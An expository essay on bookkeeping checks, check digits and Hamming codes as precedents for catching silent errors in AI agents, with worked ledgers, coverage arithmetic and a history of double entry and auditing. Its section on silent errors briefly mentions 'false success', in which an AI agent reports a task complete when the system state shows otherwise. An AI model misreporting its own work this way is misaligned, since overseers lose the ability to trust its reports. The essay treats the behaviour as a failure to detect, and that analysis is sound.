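# Double-entry bookkeeping, check digits and control totals as precedents for catching silent errors in AI systems

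## Errors, redundancy and invariants

Double-entry bookkeeping, check digits and control totals are methods of keeping records so that copying errors cause an arithmetic check to fail. A bookkeeper enters every transaction twice, as a debit and as a credit, and the two sides must agree. A bank adds a digit to each account number, computed from the other digits. A data-entry office totals the figures on a batch of forms before typing them in, then checks that the typed figures have the same total. Each method misses some errors, and accountants and engineers have spent a long time working out which ones. The question matters again because language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now copy figures and fill in records, and their mistakes often look like correct work.

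Suppose an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling other programs) has to enter three invoices from one supplier, for €120, €450 and €310, and the total of €880 from their cover sheet. If it writes €540 instead of €450, the amounts add up to €970, which shows that a figure is wrong. Now suppose it copies every figure correctly, but the third invoice came from a different firm with a similar name. The amounts still add up to €880, so adding them does not reveal that the agent has recorded a debt of €310 to a firm that sent no such bill.

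### Silent errors

Many errors announce themselves. A program crashes, or cannot find a file, and someone has to deal with it before work goes on. A silent error is a wrong output that raises no alarm and looks like a correct one. Both invoice mistakes are silent until somebody adds up the amounts, and the wrong supplier stays silent after that. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, make the same division between "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures. (Their term "silent failure" means something else, a system that delivers no output at all.)

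Ordinary software readily produces silent errors. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) studied APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another. Servers returned a success code both when a request matched nothing and when they could not interpret the request, so an agent that receives an empty answer cannot tell whether there was anything to find. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses "false success" for a related case, in which an agent reports that a task is finished but the state of the system shows otherwise.

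*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, in which errors went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents, and about 70% were discovered because a person read the output and found it odd. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where the system kept its news items, and the language model wrote it up as an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the software company Hugging Face. Wu ran the system and classified the incidents, so that percentage may not apply to other systems, but the Hugging Face case shows how a visible error can become a silent one at the next step.

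Errors also differ in their source. A clerical error is a slip in copying, posting or adding by a person or program that had the fact right, such as writing €540 for €450. A wrong judgement is a mistake about the fact itself, such as taking one firm for another. Avižienis and colleagues make much the same distinction between mistakes, which are unintended actions, and bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out wrong. Arithmetic checks work best against clerical errors, but they miss some, such as a wrong invoice date, and they catch some wrong judgements, such as an agent's incorrect decision to enter one amount without tax.

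### Redundancy, invariants and the detection rule

The total on the cover sheet is redundant, because the three amounts already determine it. Redundancy is information stored beyond what is needed to state the fact, so that someone can compare two parts of the record. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every correct record, in this case that the amounts add up to the total. Real invoices have other invariants. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) evaluates software that reads invoices, and one of its tests is whether net amount, tax and rounding add up to the gross amount.

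Verhoeff (1969), in a monograph on codes made of decimal digits, measures redundancy as the fraction of possible records that do not satisfy the invariant. If a record lists three invoice amounts, each a whole number of euros from 0 to 999, and their total, the total can take 2,998 values, and only one of them fits any given three amounts. A total written at random would therefore pass about once in 3,000 tries. How well the check protects a record depends on which errors break the invariant. It gives strong protection against random errors, but an invoice from the wrong supplier passes every time.

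A check can be written as a function h that equals zero for every correct record. If an error turns a correct record x into y, the check detects the error exactly when h(y) ≠ 0. The check therefore misses exactly those errors that turn x into another record for which h is also zero.

For the invoices, h is the sum of the three amounts minus the total:

h = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − T

Writing 540 for 450 gives h = 90, so the check detects the error. More generally, if errors change the amounts by e₁, e₂ and e₃ but leave the total unchanged, then h(y) = e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The check therefore misses errors that add to zero. One amount may be €90 too high and another €90 too low, which bookkeepers call compensating errors. Or the agent may swap the first and third invoices' amounts, which changes them by +190 and −190. The check also cannot detect a mistake in the supplier's name, because h does not depend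 on it. A record with zeros for all three amounts and the total also passes, because it gives h = 0.

A second check helps only if it catches something the first one misses. Adding the same column again will expose a slip in the first addition but never a wrong supplier. To catch that, somebody has to compare the entry with the invoice or ask the firm. Both are outside evidence, meaning either a record made by someone else or the thing the entry describes.

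Verhoeff applies the same reasoning to customer numbers. An error may produce a number that breaks the code's rule, which a program can reject without knowing anything about the customers. It may produce a number that obeys the rule but belongs to nobody, which somebody discovers later, like a mailman looking for a house that does not exist. Or it may produce another customer's number, in which case only the context can reveal the error, as in Verhoeff's example of the army drafting a grandmother into the commandos. Designing a code largely means making the most likely errors break the rule.

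This check works only if the redundant part has a separate origin. If the agent ignores the cover sheet and computes the total from the figures it has just written, it gets 120 + 540 + 310 = 970, and h is zero no matter how badly it copied them. More generally, Avižienis and colleagues write that protection relies on the redundant parts being independent of the process that creates the fault.

The other is that the invariant must hold in correct records, and sometimes it does not. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, relabelled two public collections of receipts by hand and found that 3.5% of the documents in one and 4.5% in the other broke at least one of the paper's arithmetic rules. The most common reason was confusion between decimal points and commas. Some receipts showed a discount only as a percentage, and some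 shops had added up wrong. A check on such documents will raise false alarms. To allow for rounding, Hemmer and colleagues let the two sides of an equation differ by 0.5%, which is sensible, but on a total of €880 it lets through an error of about €4.

### Coverage and the mix of errors

How much protection a check gives depends on how often the errors it misses occur. Engineers call the effectiveness of such a technique its coverage, and Avižienis and colleagues define it relative to a class of errors, as the probability that the technique works given that an error of that class has happened. To get one figure for a whole office or system, divide its errors into classes. Let f be the share of all errors that belong to a class and d the fraction of that class that the check detects. Then

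undetected share = Σ f(1 − d),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The table applies this to two imaginary offices that use the same addition check on their invoices. All the numbers are invented.

| Error class | Detected (d) | Share of errors (f), office with typists | Share of errors (f), office with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amount miscopied | 1.0 | 80% | 10% |
| Several amounts miscopied | 0.9 | 10% | 5% |
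| Invoice under the wrong supplier | 0 | 10% | 85% |
| **Undetected share** | | **11%** | **85.5%** |

With the same check, the undetected share of errors is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11 for the typists and 0.1 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 1 = 0.855 for the agent.

These shares don't show how many errors there are. If the typists make 200 errors in 10,000 invoices and the agent makes only 20, the typists leave 22 undetected and the agent about 17. The agent copies figures far better, but almost all of the improvement is in errors that the check would have caught anyway. Alarms fall from 178 to 3, so a manager who judged accuracy by the alarms would greatly overestimate the improvement. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) studied this link for computer hardware and software in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*: engineers can measure coverage by deliberately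 introducing faults, but to learn how dependable a system is they must combine coverage with the rate at which faults really occur.

Measured values of d vary as much as the invented ones. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (2023) introduced 1,000 faults of each type into a set of test programs and recorded which faults broke the programs' invariants. In a program called Streamcluster, the invariants caught about 70% of data corruptions but only about 15% of race conditions, which are timing errors between parts of a program that run at the same time. In Quicksort, they caught 80% of data corruptions and 97% of race conditions.

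An experiment with AI agents comes closer to the invoice case. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes agents that asked a database how many records met certain conditions and were given deliberately wrong counts. The invariant was that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total. When a count failed this check, the software around the agent withheld it. On six types of fault that the check can detect, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%. In a later test with six new types of fault and no language model, they fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

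The results of that second trial fit the formula exactly. The new faults produced 132 wrong counts, and the check missed 53 of them, or 40%, compared with about 2% for the original faults. A database that matched on word stems produced 32 wrong counts. The check caught none of these because the database applied the condition too loosely in the same way in both queries, so the two counts still added up. A fault that counted some records twice produced 36 wrong counts, of which the check caught 15. The check caught every wrong count from the remaining faults.

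Verhoeff calls an error immune if no code could catch it, as when a clerk correctly copies the wrong account number. Verhoeff gives the example of a system with 100 errors a day, 50 of them immune, so at least 50 go undetected whatever code is used. An extra check digit might cut the undetected errors to 55 a day. Spending twice as much might cut them to 50.5, which hardly seems worth it.

By the same arithmetic, a passed check is weaker evidence that a result is right when more of the results are faulty to begin with. Hemmer and colleagues trained a small language model from 2024 to read receipts, and kept only the results that satisfied their arithmetic rules and whose values all appeared in the receipt's text. Of the results that passed, 83.5% were right in every field in one collection, but only 25.3% were in the other, which had more complicated receipts. The checks removed a larger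 share of the faulty results in the harder collection (a little under 60%, against a little under half), but that collection had far more of them to start with.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

When the invoice amounts add up to €970 but the total on the cover sheet is €880, the check detects an error and shows its net size, but not its location. The error may be in any of the three amounts or in the total, so someone has to go back to the paper records.

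*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) addresses a practical problem with checks that only detect errors. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built two computers from 8,900 relays, or electrical switches, and two or three relays failed each day. The machines checked themselves, so the failures did not spoil any results, but work often stopped at night and at weekends because nobody was there to fix the fault. Hamming wanted a check that would also locate the error. In binary, where every digit is 0 or 1, locating an error is enough to correct it, because the correct digit must be the other one.

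The solution uses several overlapping checks. In the seven-digit version, four digits carry the data and three are redundant. The redundant digits make the number of 1s even in each of three groups: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. The number twelve becomes 0111100. If the fifth digit changes, the record becomes 0111000, and the first and third groups fail their checks while the second passes. Position 5 is the only one in the first and third groups but not the second, so the machine changes that digit back.

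The repair is right only if there was a single error. Suppose the fifth and sixth digits of the code for twelve both change, giving 0111010. The first and second checks now fail and the third holds, which points to position 3, although that digit was correct. The machine changes it too and gets 0101010, the proper code for two, which satisfies every check. If the machine had only detected the error and stopped, someone could still have found the right number. Hamming's partial remedy is an eighth digit that lets the machine recognise a double error and leave it alone. Verhoeff also thought it could be good policy to leave some detected errors uncorrected, and mentions that the Dutch population register corrected single wrong digits but deliberately did not try to correct transpositions, in which two adjacent digits change places.

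Dip and colleagues had the same problem with their wrong counts. Besides withholding a suspect count, they tried automatic repair, in which the software recounted the records by a different method. On the six new types of fault, repair gave 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones, while withholding gave 41 correct and 53 wrong. Of the 102 wrong answers, 49 came from repairs that the software had marked as verified.

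## Double entry and the trial balance, 1300 to 1900

Double entry records each transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits across a business's whole ledger must equal total credits. This invariant is a convenient check on errors, but the first people to keep books this way probably had other reasons for writing everything twice.

### Bankers, courts and Pacioli

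The earliest known traces of the method are on four pages of a ledger that Florentine bankers kept at a fair in Bologna in 1211. Sangster, in *The emergence of double entry bookkeeping*, links them to a shortage of good coins. A payment of eight pounds took more than 1,920 silver pennies, and the recipient had to check each one. Moneychangers avoided this by moving the sum from one customer's account to another's. Such a transfer needed two entries. If the banker wrote only one, the other customer's account would have no record of the money, and the banker could not prove that the transfer had happened. Both entries survive in one case, where the credit ends with a note that the debit is above, and the debit is in the account just above it on the page.

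Proof mattered because the fairs brought strangers together, and some of them did not pay. The entries of 1211 name witnesses and guarantors, and Sangster argues that the bankers were recording what a court would want to know. By the fourteenth century, courts in Florence accepted bank ledgers as proof, so when some merchants found that their own books lacked entries the bank had made in their account, they hurriedly copied them in, even if they did not know whether the bank was right. Their books then matched the bank's only because they had copied its entries.

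A ledger has to balance only if every transaction is entered as both a debit and a credit. Lee (1977), in *Coming of age of double entry*, found the earliest known commercial example of such a ledger in the accounts of Giovanni Farolfi's firm, a Florentine company with a branch in Provence. Its ledger for 1299–1300 has a debit and a credit for every item, and the firm seriously tried to balance it once a year. Historians used to consider Genoa's city accounts for 1340 the earliest example of double entry. Officials kept those accounts under a 1327 law that required the bankers' method.

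The method was therefore about two centuries old when the friar Luca Pacioli described it in a mathematics book printed in Venice in 1494. Geijsbeek translated Pacioli's treatise into English in *Ancient Double-Entry Bookkeeping* (1914) and admitted that the translation was defective in many places. Sangster and Santini, in *Lost in Translation*, found omissions and misunderstood terms in the existing translations of the treatise's first chapter. The translated chapters on checking the ledger probably have fewer such errors, since much of their content is arithmetic.

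Pacioli's merchant keeps three books. The memorandum book is a rough diary of the day's business. In the journal, the bookkeeper restates each transaction as one debit and one credit. The ledger has a separate account for each person and each kind of property. The bookkeeper posts each journal entry to the ledger by copying the debit into one account and the credit into another. Next to each ledger entry, the bookkeeper writes the page number of its other half, so that, in Geijsbeek's translation, all the entries "are chained together".

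These books recorded who owed money to whom. At the end of the year, the bookkeeper collected the gains and losses in one account and transferred the result to the owner's capital account, which showed what the business was worth. If a fire or shipwreck destroyed the ledger, Pacioli's merchant could rebuild it from the journal. Three centuries later, the third edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica (1797) gave a similar list of what a merchant's books should contain: debts, goods, and the profits and losses since the books were opened.

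Historians disagree about how much the profit figures mattered. Denzel, in *Bookkeeping as a ‘key technology’ of pre-modern commerce*, traces the debate to the sociologists Werner Sombart and Max Weber, who connected double entry with rational calculation. The economist Basil Yamey concluded that the method became useful only in the nineteenth century, when the number of joint-stock companies grew and their owners needed performance reports. Sangster objects that this view leaves out credit and the courts. The witnesses and guarantors in the ledger of 1211 support Sangster, but the argument about origins rests on four pages, and no older ledger survives to test it.

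Whatever its original purpose, the equality of total debits and total credits had become a test by 1494. Pacioli's bookkeeper adds up all the debits in the ledger, "even if there are ten thousand", and then all the credits. If the totals differ, the ledger contains a mistake.

### Four transactions

A small ledger is enough to show how this works. Each account has a debit side on the left and a credit side on the right. Roughly speaking, the debit records where the value went and the credit records where it came from. A new delivery business makes four transactions:

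1. The owner pays in €1,000. The bookkeeper debits the cash account, because the business now has the money, and credits the capital account, which records the owner's stake.
2. The business buys stock for €400 on credit. The bookkeeper debits stock and credits the supplier, to whom the business now owes €400.
3. The business pays €90 rent in cash. The bookkeeper debits rent and credits cash.
4. The business buys a van for €540 in cash. The bookkeeper debits the van account and credits cash.

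The cash account now has €1,000 on the debit side, and €90 and €540 on the credit side. The difference is a debit balance of €370, which is the money that should be in the till. Each of the other accounts has only one entry, so that entry is its balance. To draw up a trial balance, the bookkeeper lists the balances in two columns and adds up each column.

| Account | Debit (€) | Credit (€) |
|---|---|---|
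| Cash | 370 | |
| Stock | 400 | |
| Van | 540 | |
| Rent | 90 | |
| Supplier | | 400 |
| Capital | | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **1,400** | **1,400** |

Pacioli's version of the test adds up the entries instead of the balances, which here gives €2,030 on each side. The two methods differ only in the cash account, where taking the balance removes €630 from both columns. Any gap between debits and credits is therefore the same in both versions, provided that the bookkeeper calculates the balances correctly.

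Pacioli has a second test, for the cash account alone. The account must have a debit balance or none, since nobody can pay out more coins than they have. This rule can catch errors that the totals miss. If the bookkeeper entered the van at €5,400 in both accounts, the two columns would still agree, at €5,890 each, but the cash account would have an impossible credit balance of €4,490.

### What upsets the balance

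The totals disagree when a mistake affects the two sides differently. The bookkeeper may post only one half of a transaction, post different amounts to the two accounts, put an entry on the wrong side, or make an addition error. The table gives one example of each in the same ledger.

| Mistake | Total debits (€) | Total credits (€) | Difference (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent debit left out | 1,310 | 1,400 | 90 |
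| Van debited at 450, cash credited with 540 | 1,310 | 1,400 | 90 |
| Rent entered on the credit side of the rent account | 1,310 | 1,490 | 180 |
| Cash balance worked out as 380 | 1,410 | 1,400 | 10 |

In the last row, every posting is right but the subtraction is wrong. Pacioli's treatise, at least as Geijsbeek prints it, has a similar slip in an example of carrying a customer's account to a new page when the old page is full. The debits include 15 grossi, a small Venetian coin, and the credits include 3, but the remainder carried forward has 5 grossi instead of 12. If a bookkeeper crossed out the old account and listed the new one in a trial balance, the debits would be 7 grossi too low.

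The totals can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake, because debits and credits have to be equal only across a complete set of accounts. Queen Mary University of London's *Medieval accounting*, a guide to the ledgers of the Borromei bank, explains that the bookkeepers sometimes entered one half of a transaction in the main ledger and the other half in a separate book, such as the firm's secret book. The main ledger's debits and credits then differed, although the bank's books as a whole were in order.

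### Halving the difference and dividing by nine

When the totals disagree, the size of the difference suggests where to look. If they differ by €90, the simplest check is to look for a €90 transaction and see whether both halves are in the ledger.

A posting on the wrong side makes total debits and total credits differ by twice its amount, because one total is too low by that amount and the other is too high by it. Bookkeepers therefore halve the difference and look for an entry of that size. In the third row of the table, half of €180 is €90, which is the rent. If the difference is an odd number of cents, a single posting on the wrong side cannot explain it.

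Transpositions leave a different pattern. Let p and q be two neighbouring digits in a number, with q in the place worth u (1 for units, 10 for tens and so on). Since p is one place further left, it is in the place worth 10u. The two digits together contribute (10p + q)u to the number. After they change places, they contribute (10q + p)u. The number therefore changes by

(10p + q)u − (10q + p)u = 9(p − q)u,

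which is always a multiple of 9. When the bookkeeper writes 450 for 540, p is 5, q is 4 and u is 10, so the difference is 9 × 1 × 10 = 90.

The formula also helps locate the error. Dividing 90 by 9 gives 10, so if the error is a transposition of neighbouring digits, they must be in the hundreds and tens places and differ by 1. Of the four amounts in the journal, only 540 fits. The debits are too low, which points to the van account, because writing 450 for 540 in the cash account would have made the credits too low (or, after taking the cash balance, the debits too high).

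The first row of the table has the same €90 difference, although there the van entry is correct and the rent debit is missing. Because 90 is a multiple of 9, the omission looks like a transposition. The totals would also be €1,310 and €1,400 if the bookkeeper's only mistake were crediting the cash account with the rent twice. No calculation with the two totals can distinguish these cases. The bookkeeper has to open the accounts and check whether the van is recorded at €450, the rent account is empty, or the rent payment appears twice in the cash account.

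Other slips also produce differences that are multiples of 9. Every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. Rearranging its digits therefore changes it by a multiple of 9. Dropping a final zero does too. For example, writing 54 for 540 makes a difference of 486, or 9 × 54.

Other errors can also leave a difference divisible by 9 by chance, because one whole number in nine is a multiple of 9. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 100 errors that upset the balance are transpositions, and that the other 90 produce multiples of 9 only as often as chance would, which is 10 times. Only half of the differences divisible by 9 would then come from transpositions. It would still be worth looking for a transposition first, since the probability has risen from 10% to 50% and the search is quick.

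Both rules also assume a single mistake. If the bookkeeper leaves out the rent debit and also debits the van at €560, the totals differ by €70. That is not a multiple of 9, and neither €70 nor €35 appears in the journal.

### Finding the mistake

Pacioli had a slower method that does not depend on such clues. Before comparing the totals, the bookkeeper goes through the whole ledger with a helper, who holds the journal and reads out the page number for each posting. The bookkeeper turns to that page and checks that the right account has the right entry and amount. Each then puts a dot beside the entry in their own book. Neither may do this without the other, because a dot means that the entry is correct. If a ledger entry still has no dot when they finish, it should not be there. If the bookkeeper could not find a journal entry in the ledger, a posting is missing.

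In the delivery business, this check would show which error caused the €90 difference. Either the helper calls out the rent and the bookkeeper finds an empty account, or the helper calls out €540 for the van and the ledger has €450. The check would also reveal a posting to the wrong account, which leaves the totals equal. But the bookkeeper is relying on the journal being correct, so a wrong amount there goes unnoticed unless somebody also compares the journal with the memorandum book, as Pacioli recommends.

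Pacioli's bookkeeper writes the totals on a sheet only after this, with debits on the left and credits on the right, and compares the two grand totals. If they still differ, Pacioli gives no arithmetical shortcut, and the bookkeeper has to search for the mistake using "the industry and the intelligence God gave you" and the lessons of the treatise.

Checking every posting takes two comparisons per transaction, so four transactions need eight and ten thousand need twenty thousand. A bookkeeper who starts with the trial balance can skip most of these comparisons whenever the totals agree. But errors that leave the totals equal then stay in the ledger, and checking with Pacioli's dots would have caught some of them.

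Pacioli also explains how to correct a mistake without erasing anything. Suppose the €90 rent was posted by mistake to the credit side of the rent account. The bookkeeper enters €90 on the debit side to cancel it, marks both entries with a cross, and then enters another €90 on the debit side, where the rent belonged. The two new debits add up to €180, the difference that the wrong posting caused. Later readers of the account can see both the mistake and the correction.

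Surviving ledgers suggest that medieval bookkeepers took care to correct errors but missed some. *The correction of double entry bookkeeping errors in the late 14th century* examines a ledger of the Tuscan merchant Francesco Datini, mostly from 1395–6. His accountants corrected the errors they found in ways that kept the overall result fair. Earlier historians had thought they simply moved the differences to profit and loss. The Borromei bookkeepers likewise cancelled postings to the wrong account with an opposite entry, but Queen Mary University of London also marks mistakes in their ledgers that went unnoticed.

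### The algebra of a balanced ledger

In 1894 the Cambridge mathematician Arthur Cayley, in *The Principles of Book-keeping by Double Entry*, compared the theory to Euclid's theory of ratios and called it "absolutely perfect". He thought only its extreme simplicity kept it from being more interesting. Cayley states the central rule that every sum the business receives or pays comes from someone, who becomes a creditor, and goes to someone, who becomes a debtor, so it appears once on each side. Accounts such as "Cash" or "Plant" count as persons for this purpose.

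The rule is easy to write with vectors, which are simply lists of numbers in a fixed order. Take the accounts in the order cash, stock, van, rent, supplier, capital, and write debits as positive numbers and credits as negative ones. The four transactions become

t₁ = (1,000, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1,000)

t₂ = (0, 400, 0, 0, −400, 0)

t₃ = (−90, 0, 0, 90, 0, 0)

t₄ = (−540, 0, 540, 0, 0, 0)

The numbers in each vector add up to zero, because the debit and the credit are equal. Adding the four vectors, account by account, gives the balances:

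b = (370, 400, 540, 90, −400, −1,000)

These must add up to zero as well. Let s(t) be the sum of the numbers in a vector t. It makes no difference whether one first combines the transactions and then adds up the balances, or first adds up each transaction and then combines the results. So for any number of transactions,

s(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) = s(t₁) + s(t₂) + … + s(tₙ) = 0 + 0 + … + 0 = 0.

David Ellerman's 1985 paper *The Mathematics of Double Entry Bookkeeping* reaches the same result without minus signs, which is closer to how bookkeepers work. Ellerman treats an account as a pair of numbers, one for debits and one for credits. Two pairs are equivalent if they have the same balance, so the cash account can be written as [1,000 // 630] or as [370 // 0]. A pair with equal sides, such as [400 // 400], is equivalent to zero. Each transaction adds a pair of this kind to the ledger as a whole,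 so a ledger that starts at zero stays equivalent to zero.

The proof uses only the fact that each transaction has equal debits and credits, so it holds even if a transaction never took place. Suppose the bookkeeper invents a second van, debits the van account €5,000 and credits the supplier the same amount. The vector for this entry also adds up to zero, and the trial balance now has €6,400 on each side. As with the invoices, the check misses any error whose changes add up to zero.

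The trial balance also contains less redundancy than the double writing might suggest. In this ledger, any five balances determine the sixth, and the test uses no other relation. A ledger with 10,000 accounts still has only one such equation. The journal and ledger together have one for each transaction, because its debit and credit must agree. When Pacioli's helper reads out the postings one at a time, the bookkeeper can check each of these equations and see which one fails. The trial balance adds them together, which saves a great deal of work but doesn't show where the error is.

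Cayley knew that accounts could balance and still be wrong. In the booklet's example, an imaginary manufacturer ends its first year with assets of £2,330, including £80 of start-up costs that Cayley admits are not a real asset. On the other side, capital of £1,600, a debt of £525 and a profit of £205 also total £2,330. The assets include machinery that cost £500, which Cayley enters at £450 to allow for a year's wear. If the owner left it at £500, profit would rise to £255 and both sides would total £2,380. Cayley points out that machinery could stay at its original value for ten or twenty years and the accounts would still balance, leaving the owner in a "fool's paradise" of fictitious profit.

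Pacioli's merchant has the same freedom when he lists his silver and other possessions on the first day of business. Pacioli advises him to set the prices rather high, putting down 24 for something that seems to be worth 20. The bookkeeper then debits the silver account with 24 and credits capital with 24, so the ledger balances.

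## Errors that leave the books in balance

*Book-Keeping*, an article in the 1823 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, says that equal totals give only "a presumption that the books are right". Errors that equal totals don't reveal became a pressing concern later in the century, as companies multiplied and shareholders appointed auditors to examine the books.

Accountants at first disagreed about how far an auditor had to look. The English accountant Lawrence Dicksee remarked on this in 1892, in the first edition of his manual for auditors (Chandler, *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*, 1996). The American edition, Dicksee's *Auditing* (1909), repeats much of the English text word for word. It lists three objects of an audit: detecting fraud, technical errors and errors of principle. A technical error is, roughly, a fault in the bookkeeping, such as a missing entry or a wrong posting.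 In an error of principle, the right amount goes into the wrong kind of account, as when a bookkeeper records a van as an expense.

Dicksee listed fraud because it was important, but pointed out that a thief can hide it only through an error of one of the other two kinds. Suppose a clerk buys a bicycle with the firm's money and enters it under repairs. The clerk owes the firm that money, and the debt is an asset, so recording it as an expense is an error of principle. The ledger would look the same if the clerk had made an honest mistake.

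Pixley (1901), in *Auditors*, instead divided errors into those of omission, commission and principle. Clerks could do most of the comparing of one book with another, but only the qualified accountant searched for errors of principle.

Students today learn a longer list. AQA's *Verification of accounting records*, part of an English exam board's syllabus for school-leavers, lists six classes of error that a trial balance does not reveal. Pixley used the same names for three of them, errors of omission, commission and principle. The other three are errors of original entry, complete reversal and compensating errors.

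### Six classes in one ledger

The delivery business with four transactions illustrates each class of error. When its books are right, both columns of the trial balance total €1,400. Its cash, stock and van are worth €1,310, before any allowance for wear. It has paid €90 in rent and sold nothing yet, so it has made a €90 loss.

The table gives one example of each class. In the last two columns, a plus sign means the books show too much, and a minus sign means they show too little.

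| Class | Correct entry (€) | Wrong entry (€) | Total of each column (€) | Error in profit (€) | Error in assets (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Debit stock 400, credit supplier 400 | None | 1,000 | 0 | −400 |
| Commission | Debit stock 400, credit supplier 400 | Debit stock 400, credit another supplier 400 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Principle | Debit van 540, credit cash 540 | Debit repairs 540, credit cash 540 | 1,400 | −540 | −540 |
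| Original entry | Debit van 540, credit cash 540 | Debit van 450, credit cash 450 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 (van −90, cash +90) |
| Complete reversal | Debit rent 90, credit cash 90 | Debit cash 90, credit rent 90 | 1,490 | +180 | +180 |
| Compensating | Debit van 540, debit rent 90 (both credited to cash) | Debit van 450, debit rent 90 twice (cash correct) | 1,400 | −90 | −90 |

Debits equal credits in every row. The omission and the reversal change the total, but the bookkeeper has no separate figure to check it against, so a trial balance of €1,000 looks as correct as one of €1,400.

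#### Omission

An omission is hard to find from the books alone because there is no entry to examine. In *Study tips*, an article for trainee bookkeepers, Myers (2020) gives the example of someone who deletes an email before downloading the attached invoice.

The damage depends on which transaction is missing. Without the stock purchase, the business appears to have €400 less stock and €400 less debt, and its profit is unaffected for now. If the rent is missing instead, the €90 loss disappears and the cash account has €460 instead of €370. Both columns still add up to €1,400, because the extra €90 in cash replaces the rent.

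Pixley therefore wanted auditors to start from documents from an independent source. If a railway company had sold spare land, for instance, the solicitor's bill would mention the sale, and the auditor could look for the money in the cash book. Some omissions were deliberate. Pixley mentions insurance managers who hid letters about heavy losses until the books had closed, and companies that left expenses out of their first accounts because they had not yet paid them.

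Entering a transaction twice also leaves the books in balance, but AQA's list has no category for it. aCOWtancy's *Nature of accounting errors*, a set of notes for accountancy students, covers it under omission, while the exam-preparation company Achievable treats it as a separate category. If the delivery business entered its stock invoice twice, each column would total €1,800, and the business might pay the supplier twice.

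#### Commission

In an error of commission, the bookkeeper uses the wrong account of the right kind. When the €400 goes to another supplier's account, profit, total assets and total debts are still correct. But the business may pay a firm it owes nothing, while its real supplier waits for the money.

The bookkeeper might also enter the rent under repairs. Pixley observes that putting an expense under the wrong heading does not change the net result, but argues that shareholders have a right to know how the company spent their money, so that they can object.

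The term has had other meanings. Pixley used it for wrong entries in general, whether accidental or deliberate. aCOWtancy's *Types of error* includes addition mistakes, which a trial balance can catch. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether the totals will agree.

#### Principle

In Myers's example of an error of principle, machinery that cost £10,000 was recorded in the maintenance and repairs account. The bookkeeper corrects this by debiting machinery and crediting maintenance and repairs with £10,000. In the delivery business, recording the van under repairs raises the loss from €90 to €630 and cuts the assets from €1,310 to €770.

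This kind of error also affects later years. Suppose the van will last five years and then be worth nothing. If it is in the right account, the bookkeeper charges a fifth of its cost, €108, as an expense each year. Charging the whole €540 at once makes the first year's profit €432 too low and the profit in each of the next four years €108 too high. The errors cancel out by the end of the fifth year, but anyone who used the yearly profits to judge the business had wrong figures every year.

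The opposite error makes a business look better than it is. If the owner pays €90 for a van repair and adds it to the van's recorded value, profit and assets are both €90 too high. Pixley told auditors to look for this.

An error of principle is often a misjudgement by someone who believes the entry is correct. But a bookkeeper who knows that a van is an asset may also pick "repairs" from a list by accident. Both mistakes produce the same entry, so "error of principle" describes the fault in the ledger, not its cause.

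#### Original entry

In an error of original entry, a wrong amount goes into the first record and from there into both accounts, so the books still balance. A transposition upsets the balance only when it affects one account and not the other. AQA lists transposition among the errors that a trial balance could reveal, and it does so if the journal is correct and only the van account has €450.

If the bookkeeper instead misreads the invoice and writes €450 in the journal, both accounts receive €450. The van account is €90 too low, the cash account is €90 too high, and both columns add up to €1,400. Achievable gives a similar example, in which a payment of $839 becomes $893 on both sides, and calls this an error of original entry.

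In handwritten books, a clerk copies each amount three times: from the invoice to the journal, then from the journal to the debited account and to the credited account. If a transposition is equally likely each time, one in three happens before posting and leaves the books in balance. With accounting software, a person usually types the amount once and the program posts it to both accounts, so almost every transposition happens before posting. The software makes fewer mistakes than a clerk would, but its trial balance is much less likely to reveal a transposition.

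In the van example, the error only moves €90 from one asset to another. If the bookkeeper wrote the rent as €9 in the journal, the reported loss would fall from €90 to €9.

#### Complete reversal

In a complete reversal, the bookkeeper enters the right amount in the right two accounts but swaps the debit and the credit. The entry then adds the €90 rent to cash instead of subtracting it, so cash is €180 too high and the books show a €90 profit instead of a €90 loss.

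To correct this, the bookkeeper debits rent and credits cash with €180. This is twice the payment, just as the correction for a single posting on the wrong side is twice the amount posted. The columns agree because both halves of the entry are wrong, whereas an error in only one half would have upset the balance.

### Two errors that cancel

An error in any of the first five classes involves only one mistake, and the books stay in balance whatever the amount. Compensating errors involve two mistakes whose amounts must match. In the table, the van debit is €90 too low and the bookkeeper has posted the rent debit twice, which adds €90. If the rent had been €80, the trial balance would have shown a difference of €10.

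Myers gives the example of two discount accounts, one with a debit balance and one with a credit balance, that are both £20 too low. Myers considers such coincidences unlikely, and a rough calculation supports this when the errors are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month has a 5% chance of an error in the customers' accounts and a separate 5% chance of one in the suppliers' accounts. Both happen in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of months. If the second error has a one in 200 chance of exactly cancelling the first, the two will cancel in one month out of 80,000.

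The calculation no longer holds if one cause can produce both errors. If such a cause occurs in one month out of 1,000, it will produce about 80 times as many cancelling pairs as coincidence does.

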